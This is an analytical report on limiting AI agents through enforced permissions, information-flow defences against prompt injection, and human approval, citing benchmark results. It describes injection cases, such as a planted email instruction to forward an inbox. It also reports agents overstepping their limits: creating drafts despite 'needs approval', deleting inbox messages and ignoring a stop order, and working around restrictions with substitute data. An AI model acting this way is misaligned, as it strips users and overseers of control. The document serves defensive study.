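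AWS recommends slowing agents down as they approach a daily budget, and reserving abrupt stops for individual runs that are out of control. This works for spending, where a slow agent is usually better than a stopped one. For the 60 workloads, slowing the agent would only make the gap longer. It would be better to check before the job starts that the allowance covers all of it, or to replace the workloads one at a time, so that a refusal leaves at most one missing. Spending caps can also leave room for an orderly stop. Ye and Tan hold back 10–15% of a shared budget for coordination and unexpected costs, and an operator could keep a similar reserve that the agent can use only to save its work or undo its last step.

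## What do enforced rules miss, and what do they cost?

There are three arguments against relying on infrastructure alone. The first is that infrastructure can only enforce rules that a machine can check, and people want many limits that they can't state that way. The second is that tight limits block useful work, and the third is that writing the rules still requires someone's attention.

### Limits that no setting can express

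Developers often put security rules for Claude Code in their CLAUDE.md files. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many of these rules Claude Code's settings could enforce.

The sample was 481 public projects that a GitHub search returned in August 2026. A program split each project's file into lines and sentences and kept the 4,661 segments that contained words such as "must", "never" or "ask before". A language model then judged whether ignoring each segment could cause security or privacy harm. For those that could, it also judged whether Claude Code documents a built-in control, such as a deny rule or a sandbox setting, that would apply the whole rule without extra code. It marked 870 segments as security rules and found a control for 144 of them, or 16.6%.

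Yan thinks the true share is much lower, at about 4.4%. Two security practitioners labelled 180 of the segments without seeing the model's answers or each other's, and then settled their disagreements. By their standard, only 35% of the model's matches were real. The model had also missed about a third of the real security rules. Correcting for both errors gives

(144 × 0.35) / (870 × 0.894 / 0.672) ≈ 50 / 1,157 ≈ 0.044

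where 0.894 is the share of the model's 870 rules that really concerned security, and 0.672 is the share of real security rules that it found.

The model's usual mistake was to notice a command that a deny rule could block and overlook the rest of the sentence. A deny rule can fully enforce "do not run rails credentials", because the ban has no exceptions. The practitioners rejected four kinds of match:

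- The rule has a condition, such as publishing a package only when cutting a release. A deny rule would block the legitimate releases too.
- The rule concerns content, such as never committing secrets. Permission rules match commands and file paths but do not read what a file contains.
- The rule depends on meaning or on the state of a system. One file let a program's backend read a certain balance but never change it, which no rule about file paths can express.
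- The rule concerns where data goes, such as letting only calls to language models leave the network.

Most of these rules could arguably be enforced with custom code. Yan counted only controls that need no code, but a secret scanner, for example, can stop many secrets from reaching a repository. Developers may also leave a rule out of CLAUDE.md once they have put it in their settings, so the rules in the file could be harder to enforce than average. The projects were mostly small and new, and 58% had no stars, GitHub's usual sign of popularity. On a second collection of files, the model's uncorrected estimate was 25.1%, compared with 16.6% on the first. But custom checks take time to write and maintain, and some rules would still need judgement. A scanner that recognises access keys by their format can't reliably tell whether a paragraph in a log reveals a customer's secret.

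### Permitted steps that are still wrong

Even an exact rule can miss harm that doesn't show in any single tool call. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. The agent may have permission for every call it makes, but the order is based on wrong information.

Zabolotnii proposes a set of mandatory checks on the task as a whole, for instance on whether its information is fresh. If any check fails or returns no result, the agent can't act. In a test of a version for coding agents, a model from another company wrote 124 cases without seeing the checks, 79 of them with a planted fault. The checks let through 35 of the 79 (44%). A different rule, which added up risk scores, let through the same number even after tuning. Neither could respond to a fault that nothing had been set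 up to detect. The cases were synthetic, so the miss rate is weak evidence about real work, but the same difficulty would affect any list of checks that people write in advance.

Steps that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. Wei and Xiong point out that if two agents working on the same task each have permission to make one purchase, they will make two. A shared limit with reservations, like the one for parallel spending, would prevent this. Wei and Xiong argue that operators should limit an agent's effects: what it reads, what it discloses and to whom, what it changes and what it spends. Each tool would need an accurate description of its effects, and someone would have to recheck that description whenever the tool changed. Wei and Xiong prove that enforcement works if the descriptions are accurate, but they have not measured it in use.

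### Checking plans and data flows

Several working systems look beyond the single call, mainly to stop prompt injection. Progent, the system in which a model drafts rules for ordinary code to enforce, still checks one call at a time but changes its rules as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to do the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes permission to post there. This needs approval because it widens the agent's access. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages only to that name, which needs no approval. If a later email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, no rule allows it.

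Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. With an approver that accepted every request for wider access, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, where some of the attackers' tools closely resembled legitimate ones, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

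CaMeL goes further and fixes the plan in advance. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program containing every tool call the task might need. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from, so it can also block private data from being sent to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Text planted in an email or web page can alter a value or affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a step.

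*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in teams of agents, using only the fixed plans and no rules about data. Averaged over five models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks all passed from one agent to another. An agent would copy text from a web page into its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Sending instructions and data separately stopped these attacks.

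Flowsh, a 2026 system, checks the effects of shell commands. It records which files a command reads and which sites it contacts, and labels the command's data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. It holds back file changes until the command has finished, then applies them if the labels allow it, and it checks each network request before sending it. A command can download a public page without approval, but if it has read both untrusted text and a confidential file, the same request needs approval because it could carry the file's contents. Flowsh can therefore catch some leaks that an ordinary allowlist would permit because they go through approved destinations.

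| System | What it checks | Successful attacks, without and with it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The tool and arguments of each call | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| CaMeL | Whether the call belongs to a plan made from the user's request | 12.9% and 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer, on a separate benchmark |
| Flowsh, with nobody to approve exceptions | The data a command has read before each effect | 100% and 0% | Down from 94.1% to 58.8% |

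These results come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls everything the model writes after it reads the planted text, which is why every attack succeeded without a defence.

Flowsh completed 88.2% of the same tasks with an ideal approver, who refuses every attack and allows everything else. It requested 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that had to request approval for every call it couldn't show to be safe. Real approvers are far from ideal, as Anthropic's testers showed. But in 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so it would at least reach approvers before they were tired. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether the extra information about data flows helps people decide.

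Without an approver, an ordinary sandbox modelled on Claude Code's completed 76.5% of the tasks, more than Flowsh did. It let through 3 of 39 attacks, while Flowsh let through none. Many users might prefer that trade. The difference in attacks stopped could be chance, so the better argument for Flowsh is that its design also covers attacks that nobody thought to test.

AgentDojo probably makes defences that rely on a plan look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it discovers. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and in which some third-party instructions are helpful, such as a shop's notice to log in before paying. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks because the necessary steps weren't in its plan. Progent also completed far fewer tasks, because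 choosing the right rules was harder with more tools. More capable models may lose less, although no model can plan for a step it can't foresee. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the two strongest models lost 13.4 points with CaMeL.

Fides is more flexible because it hides untrusted text from the planning model but lets the agent read the text if it accepts tighter restrictions afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. This flexibility can greatly increase token use, though. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL, because Fides calls the planning model again at every step.

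Tracking data also doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept that it can replace human approval for security but not for catching a model's errors. The cleanup agent at Anthropic deleted 200 workloads because of an empty filter, with no planted instructions involved, so a check that looked only for untrusted influence would have allowed the command.

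### How much work tight limits block

Noyan's classifier, which withheld a needed permission in more than a fifth of tasks, showed that a narrow scope can stop legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the effect on agents doing the work. They ran 12 models, each in a coding harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done through a command line. Each agent tried each task three times at three levels of restriction:

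- Open: the agent had full administrator rights and an unrestricted network.
- No administrator rights: the agent ran as an ordinary user, with nothing else changed.
- Strict: the agent could also reach only a fixed list of websites and write only to a few folders. Davidovich and colleagues based this level on security controls from NIST, the US standards agency.

Linux enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent discovered a limit only when something failed.

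Before comparing the agents, Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each task was still possible at the strict level. For 50 tasks the benchmark's own solution still worked, and for another 32 they wrote a new one that complied with the limits. The remaining seven were impossible because they required something the policy forbids. On the 82 possible tasks, the runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
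|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights, one of the most ordinary restrictions a company can impose. The network and file limits together accounted for only another 1.8 points.

The agents rarely gave up when the system refused them. To see what they did instead, Davidovich and colleagues read 200 strict-level runs by one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, on two tasks. The agent rebuilt tools from their source code or found substitute data. The median cost of a run roughly tripled, and nearly all the increase came from building these workarounds. The agent still succeeded 84% of the time on one task, but its success rate fell from 90% to 29% on the other. A rebuilt tool may be just as good as the original,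 but a user who asked for results on one dataset may not want them on another. Because agents keep trying, they can also use up a budget before anyone learns that an overly tight limit is the problem.

The effect of the restrictions also depended on the model. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least at the strict level, by 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per task rose by only 16%, but its success rate fell by 18 points. An operator who picks a model by its unrestricted score may therefore pick the wrong one for a restricted system.

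There is a good case that these losses are tolerable. Most of the 7.4-point drop came from the 32 tasks whose usual solution no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Success on the other 50 barely changed. An operator can often find out which tasks a policy will disrupt by running a known solution under it, then change the policy for those tasks or give them to a person. The seven impossible tasks are not really a failure of the agents or the limits if the organisation intends the restrictions in its policy.

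Some of the loss may also come from agents not knowing the rules. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of Fides that tells the agent which policies apply to its tools and has it plan around them. With one OpenAI model and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 50.1% for Fides. Both enforced the same policies, so a written explanation of an enforced limit seems to recover some of the work the limit would otherwise block. Nobody has tried this with the restrictions in *Permission Denied*, where it might also keep agents from repeatedly trying a closed connection.

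### Attention when somebody writes the rule

An enforced limit requires attention when someone sets it rather than each time it applies, and many people set limits badly or in a hurry. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that allows shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or contact a server as easily as a shell command.

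These percentages could refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, and in the second, about a quarter of all users wrote a very broad rule. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had ever used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

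Some of these choices are sensible. A developer working in a disposable container with nothing valuable in it risks little by allowing everything, though the figures don't show how many developers were working that way. But many of the rules probably come from the same fatigue that makes people approve prompts by reflex. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards turning checks off altogether. Someone who allows all Python programs so that tests can run without interruption is making another hurried decision, and Claude Code will apply it to every later Python program. Auto mode suspends such rules, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

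One careful decision can still be better than hundreds of hurried ones. Suppose ten dangerous requests reach a developer over several months. At the rate of Anthropic's testers, the developer would approve 8.6 of them on average. Suppose the developer instead spends an afternoon on a rule that has an 80% chance of being right. A correct rule stops all ten requests and a mistaken one stops none, so two get through on average. Even a mistaken rule is only slightly worse than the prompts. A reviewer who caught 90% of the requests would let only one through, so the rule's advantage depends on how hurried the reviewer would otherwise be.

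However, the rule's errors all occur at once, as a small example from Prudentia shows. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the agent can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Kolluri and colleagues designed this to reduce interruptions, and a user with only one decision to make has more reason to read the email properly. But if the user endorses an email that contains a planted instruction, the system will treat that instruction as trusted too, and none of the actions that follow from it will need approval.

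When a rule is too strict, it stops somebody's work and they complain, but a rule that is too loose usually goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. People therefore have many more occasions to loosen rules than to tighten them, which may be part of why allow-rules were spreading so quickly.

Developers who write a rule in CLAUDE.md get even less feedback. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" because developers can't tell whether a control enforces a rule or the model merely reads it. The wording doesn't help either, since rules that begin with "never" are often no more enforceable than rules that begin with "always". Yan suggests that coding tools should show beside each rule whether a control enforces it.

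Even careful readers of the documentation can misunderstand a control. Yan's study relied on a reference table of Claude Code's controls, and a later audit found that the table described one setting as restricting the agent to certain folders, when it actually gives the agent access to more. The table was also imprecise about the network sandbox, where a list of approved sites blocks nothing unless the developer turns on another setting. Neither error changed the study's results, but a developer who made the same mistakes would have had weaker protection in every session than they thought.

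Testing can catch mistakes like these. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues' system tried the forbidden operations to confirm that they failed, tried some ways around the limits, and confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If a required test failed, the agent did not start. An operator can't test in this way whether a person will be paying attention in the future. The tidying agent's operator could ask a colleague to create a worthless workload and then try to delete it with the agent's credential. This would take a few minutes, and the operator could repeat it whenever the credential or the cluster's permissions change.

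## What is the case for keeping people in the decision?

The case for keeping people in the decision rests more on their knowledge of the task and the need for somebody to answer for the result than on their vigilance. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

### What only the user knows

Suppose two engineers tell the tidying agent to clean up their old workloads, and each has a training job that has been paused for a month. One has abandoned the job, while the other plans to resume it when new data arrives. The instructions and the state of the cluster are identical, so a reviewer that reads only these must give both engineers the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. A more capable model would do no better, because only the engineers know whether they still need their jobs. Asking them would settle it in a few seconds.

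*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from email. Someone asks for the details of a family reunion, and the agent has to decide whether to forward them. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) use such cases to argue that human participation in agents' security decisions is indispensable. They cite tests on underspecified tasks in which letting agents ask for clarification improved success by up to 74%. This is good evidence that people supply information the agent lacks, although the tests measured task completion, not harm prevented.

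The user can sometimes supply the information before the agent starts work, as when an engineer names the workloads to delete. But users can't foresee every question, because new ones come up as the agent learns more about the task. Wang and colleagues suggest having a model look for ambiguities before the work starts, when the user is already thinking about the task and an interruption causes little disruption.

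### People want different limits

The right policy depends on the person, so even a careful policy that a company sets for all its users will suit some of them badly. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would be too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share passport details.

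Software practitioners disagree about what an agent should be allowed to do. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of those who answered the questions on permissions would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights, so a large minority might allow each. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion entirely. One person's limits can also vary by setting, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

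Software can learn some of these preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied what influences people's permission decisions and used the findings to predict those decisions. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that their system was about 85% accurate on more than 7,000 decisions, and more than 94% accurate when it was confident.

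But these percentages measure agreement with what people chose, which may differ from what they wanted. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would predict their decisions with 97% accuracy without protecting anyone. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. A system trained on their later decisions would learn some of that carelessness.

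### What companies had deployed by April 2026

Wang and colleagues also appeal to industry practice. They reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in production and 26 security plugins, and sorted the protections into five kinds.

| Protection | Systems that had it, out of 21 | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration, such as choosing permitted folders | 16 | Before or during the work |
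| Runtime approval | 15 | At each sensitive action |
| Policy specification | 14 | Beforehand, by writing rules |
| Trust labelling, which marks sources as trusted or not | 0 | When labelling the data |
| Intent anchoring, in which software checks actions against the user's request | 0 | Only when making the request |

They read this as a natural experiment. Established companies, startups and open-source projects had independently arrived at designs that involve people, and none relied on a model to judge what the user intended.

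The survey supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. It is good evidence that people should decide what an agent may do, but much weaker evidence about whether they should approve each step. Of the three common protections, only runtime approval needs a person's attention when the agent acts. People set folder limits and write policies beforehand, and code can then enforce the limits and some of the policies. Companies may also have chosen permission prompts because prompts are easy to build.

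The zero for intent anchoring no longer describes the industry, and may not have done so even in April. By then Anthropic had already described auto mode, which judges actions partly by what the user asked for. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. If widespread use is evidence that a design works, some of that evidence now supports intent anchoring.

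Wang and colleagues' other arguments don't depend on which products companies sell. One is that using one model to guard another creates a circular dependency, because text that fools the agent may also fool its guard. Hiding untrusted text from the guard, as auto mode does, reduces this weakness. Attackers can also fool people, as Anthropic's phishing exercise showed.

They also argue that stating a limit directly is more reliable than having a model infer it. That is right about enforcement, but the user may still state the wrong limit.

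Wang and colleagues accept that human participation currently works badly. They answer the objection that human review can't keep up with agents by pointing to a similar problem with browser warnings, which researchers made more effective by simplifying them and showing fewer. This is a reason to work on better prompts, but it doesn't show that good enough ones exist for agents.

### When a model answers for the user

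None of this helps if the user only appears to be making the decision. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Where an agent allowed it, they granted a small set of permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They tried the available settings, then revoked the access to check whether it ended.

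The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when that action was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the request was marked as not requiring approval. Claude's explanation, when asked, was that it had inferred permission from the prompt, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Michael and Roesner reproduced the problem at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The only way they found to prevent it was to block the tool.

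An unsent draft does little harm, and a user who has just asked for one may be glad not to see a prompt. But according to the setting, users would decide for themselves. Someone who relied on that might have given Claude more access than they would have with a model reviewing the requests.

Cowork had a different fault. Michael and Roesner could not find a way within the app to withdraw its permission to read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an old one stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. Users could end the access only by uninstalling the app or through the operating system, if it offered a way.

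Researchers found no permissions to set in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. The agent used Gmail without asking for approval, although ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every Gmail action. Codex had clearer controls, with automatic review off by default. Users could turn it on or off at any time, but only for all tools at once. These products change quickly, so some of this behaviour may be different now.

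Research prototypes also have gaps. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions and judged them on whether they required little work from the user, had rules with a formal basis, and enforced those rules the same way every time. No system fully met all three criteria, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Michael and Roesner agree with Wang and colleagues that users need control, but they want enforcement that relies less on asking users.

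### Plans and single actions

The form of a request seems to affect how people respond. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents and 3% of its requests for single actions. A plan describes the whole job in terms the user chose, so the user can compare it with what they meant. This comparison is harder with a single command, which is several steps removed from the user's goal.

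It is tempting to conclude that people review plans more carefully, but the same level of care could produce both numbers. Imagine a user who rejects 90% of the requests they have reason to reject, and 2% of the rest. If 42% of plans deserved rejection, this user would reject

0.42 × 0.90 + 0.58 × 0.02 ≈ 0.39

of them. If only 1.1% of single actions deserved it, the user would reject about 3%. Plans may well be wrong that often, because a user can object to a choice of tool or to doing the steps in another order. Most of these objections would have nothing to do with safety.

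Nobody appears to have measured whether people detect danger better in plans, which would require hiding a dangerous step in some plans and counting how many people reject them, as Anthropic did with single commands. A plan is also a limited safeguard because the agent may depart from it, and a step such as "remove unused workloads" can look fine while the command that carries it out matches every workload on the cluster.

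Approval can also come partway through a task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when one early mistake could force them to start again. This is evidence of people's preferences, and it is consistent with the idea that they engage more with decisions that affect their work.

### What interruptions show

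Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026). New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rose from roughly 20% among new users to more than 40% among experienced users.

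Resilient Cyber sees a deliberate change of strategy, from checking every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less convinced and says experienced users don't intervene much more often. They interrupt 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and the difference may partly reflect longer turns. If experienced users' turns lasted 1.8 times as long, both groups would interrupt equally often per hour. The very longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, but that figure covers all users and is little evidence of how long an experienced user's typical turn lasts.

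More interruptions would not prove that people detect problems better. People sometimes interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds, and nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption and didn't get one. People who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who leave early, and may give the agent harder work.

A person may also step in too late. Anthropic's cleanup agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds. At a steady rate, about 133 of them would have been gone after a minute. Telling an agent to stop works only if the agent obeys or something outside it ends the run. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

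This kind of supervision also weakens under pressure. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents, but 40.2% let them run with little active monitoring. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, said they shipped the agent's work without reading any of it because it passed a test.

### Letting users write the rules

If people know what they want and tire of repeating it, they could state it once. Yan tested this with a third group of 35 people in the simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

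| Who settled the permissions | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The user, at every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model for some actions, the user for the rest | 53.9% | 10 |
| The user's own rules, with prompts where a rule said "ask" | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The group that wrote its own rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without requiring anyone's further attention.

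It isn't clear why the rule-writing group approved so much. Some of its strictest members had already blocked actions with "never", so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. But that can't be the main reason, because 60.4% of all overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already been careful. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the rule-writing group's difference from the group asked about every action was statistically significant, but its difference from the group with the model was not. Yan had also extended recruitment for the rule-writing group alone, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

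The choice of "ask" shows that people want to make these decisions themselves, but not that doing so makes them safer. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control regardless of what they let through.

Brigham and colleagues built a system called Janus and used it to compare six permission assistants, which involve the user in different ways, across three scenarios with three simulated users. They found that user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and that help from AI could make the decisions less tiring. No single design was best in every situation. Yan notes that one assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and that a rule which suited one case might not suit a later one.

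The simulated users let Brigham and colleagues see how a design handles a given kind of answer, including one from a tired user, but they can't show how often real people would give that answer. Together, Janus and Yan's experiment suggest that a good answer from the user is worth having and that many designs fail to get one.

### Refusing what nobody foresaw

A person can also object to an action that no one thought to list in a rule beforehand. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, even though it was working in a confined environment. When an agent wants to delete something, the interviewee asks why and, if the reason is good, does the deletion personally.

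People in the middle of other work rarely manage this, though. Anthropic's testers refused few of the dangerous commands that the model reviewer missed.

A refusal may also cover less than the person thinks. The same interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task. Codex may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password. The second kind of refusal would be much stronger if the harness or service then withdrew the relevant access.

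Another group of complaints concerned access that the user had granted. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change a single project, and the agent changed others as well. The permissions allowed this. The user recognised the mistake only after it had happened, because they knew what they had asked for.

### Someone has to answer for the result

When an agent deletes a colleague's training job, the colleague can't usefully hold the model responsible. Somebody has to explain what happened, repair the damage, and have the authority to prevent it next time. A person who knows they will have to do this has a reason to ask questions that the agent has no reason to ask.

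Accountability is a strong argument for naming a responsible person, but a weaker one for having that person approve every action. If an engineer answers a hundred prompts a day and misses the one that matters, the company has someone to blame, but the engineer had little chance of preventing the mistake. The person who decides which credential the agent receives, or how many deletions it may make, is also accountable and has more time to think.

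Accountability also needs records that show who did what. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the company is slow to notice.

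### What official guidance and law ask for

That document is joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, published in May 2026. It asks for both enforced limits and human involvement. Under the guidance, organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should check permissions each time an agent uses them instead of once at startup. In one of its scenarios, someone outside the IT group asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An enforced limit on either the agent or the requester would have prevented this.

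The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists human oversight beside strict privilege controls in its summary of the guidance. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the agency wants people to approve high-impact or sensitive actions, and wants agents to gain autonomy only as confidence grows. Privilege controls complement this oversight because if an organisation confines its agents to low-risk tasks, people should have few high-impact actions to approve. Security On Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance* reports that the agencies also call for explicit accountability.

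In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper for comment on how organisations could use existing standards such as OAuth to identify software agents, authorise them and record what they do. The proposed controls are mainly enforced limits, but they also involve people because the records should link an agent's actions to whoever it acts for. The paper proposes a project and imposes no requirements.

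Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The stop function is a technical requirement, but a person has to decide to use it. The Act's separate requirements on robustness and cybersecurity also include technical protections.

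These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. An agent that tidies a computing cluster would probably fall into neither category.

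Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action taken by the systems it covers, but it does require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A company whose only oversight was an employee approving hundreds of prompts a day would struggle to show that this oversight was effective.

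## Which actions should get which control?

Nobody can carefully review every action of a busy agent, so whoever deploys it has to choose which actions need human review. The published schemes for choosing use similar criteria: whether the action can be undone, how much damage it could do, and whether a mistake would be obvious. They also cover how often the action occurs, whether a rule can describe the acceptable cases, and whether a reviewer has the expertise and time to judge the rest.

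### Loud failures and the second key

Malhotra's general rule is that agents may take actions whose failures are easy to notice, while people keep those whose failures could go unnoticed. For example, one of his team's agents manages unreliable software tests. The agent may unskip tests, but only the engineer on duty may skip them, which stops them from blocking code changes. If the agent wrongly unskips a test, builds visibly fail and a person can easily restore the skip. If it wrongly skips one, a bug can reach production while every check still passes.

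Under the undo test, the system logs an action and lets it proceed if the agent could restore the previous state by itself and the possible damage from a mistake is acceptable. Otherwise the action needs a second key, which means somebody else has to authorise it, using access the agent doesn't have, and record why they agreed. For example, an agent can switch a new feature on for test systems and the company's own staff, watch for bug reports, and switch it off again. It can propose releasing the feature to customers, but somebody else has to approve the release using the production key.

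The choice of control should depend on both whether people would notice a mistake and whether they could undo it. When the agent deleted 200 workloads, the failure was obvious, but nobody could recover the running jobs. A skipped test is easy to restore, but only if someone knows that skipping it was wrong.

Malhotra applies the undo test loosely to deletions. He says that nobody can undelete a running job in another engineer's namespace, yet he asks for a second key only once the agent has used up its hourly cap. Applied strictly, the test would require the key for the first such deletion too. The looser version makes sense if most of what the agent deletes is abandoned, but the agent could still delete a month of an engineer's training without a second key.

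### What counts as undoing an action

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) classifies actions by their consequences as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. Restoring a local file doesn't retract a release that already contains it, and cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that somebody has copied. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

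IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. An agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as production deployments.

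Dayos counts that first group as fully reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can copy files long before the next audit, and changing the password again won't undo that. Access to sensitive systems probably belongs with the requests that need approval. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend stronger warnings or extra confirmation when consequences are hard to reverse, instead of treating all actions of one type as equally risky.

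### Scores and separate conditions

Some designs combine the criteria into one number. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that repairs server failures and calculates

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

where B is the action's estimated blast radius, B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration in the same incident, and r is how easily someone can undo the action, from 0 to 1. Rolling back a configuration has an r of 0.90 and a restart has 0.10. By default, the system acts alone if the result is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

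Dividing by B_max is a problem because it makes an action's score depend on the other options available. Suppose the blast radius is the number of servers affected. If the only option is to restart one server, B equals B_max, the score is 0.10, and the system asks. If another option would affect 1,000 servers, restarting 440 scores 1 − 0.44 × 0.90 ≈ 0.60, and the system goes ahead without asking.

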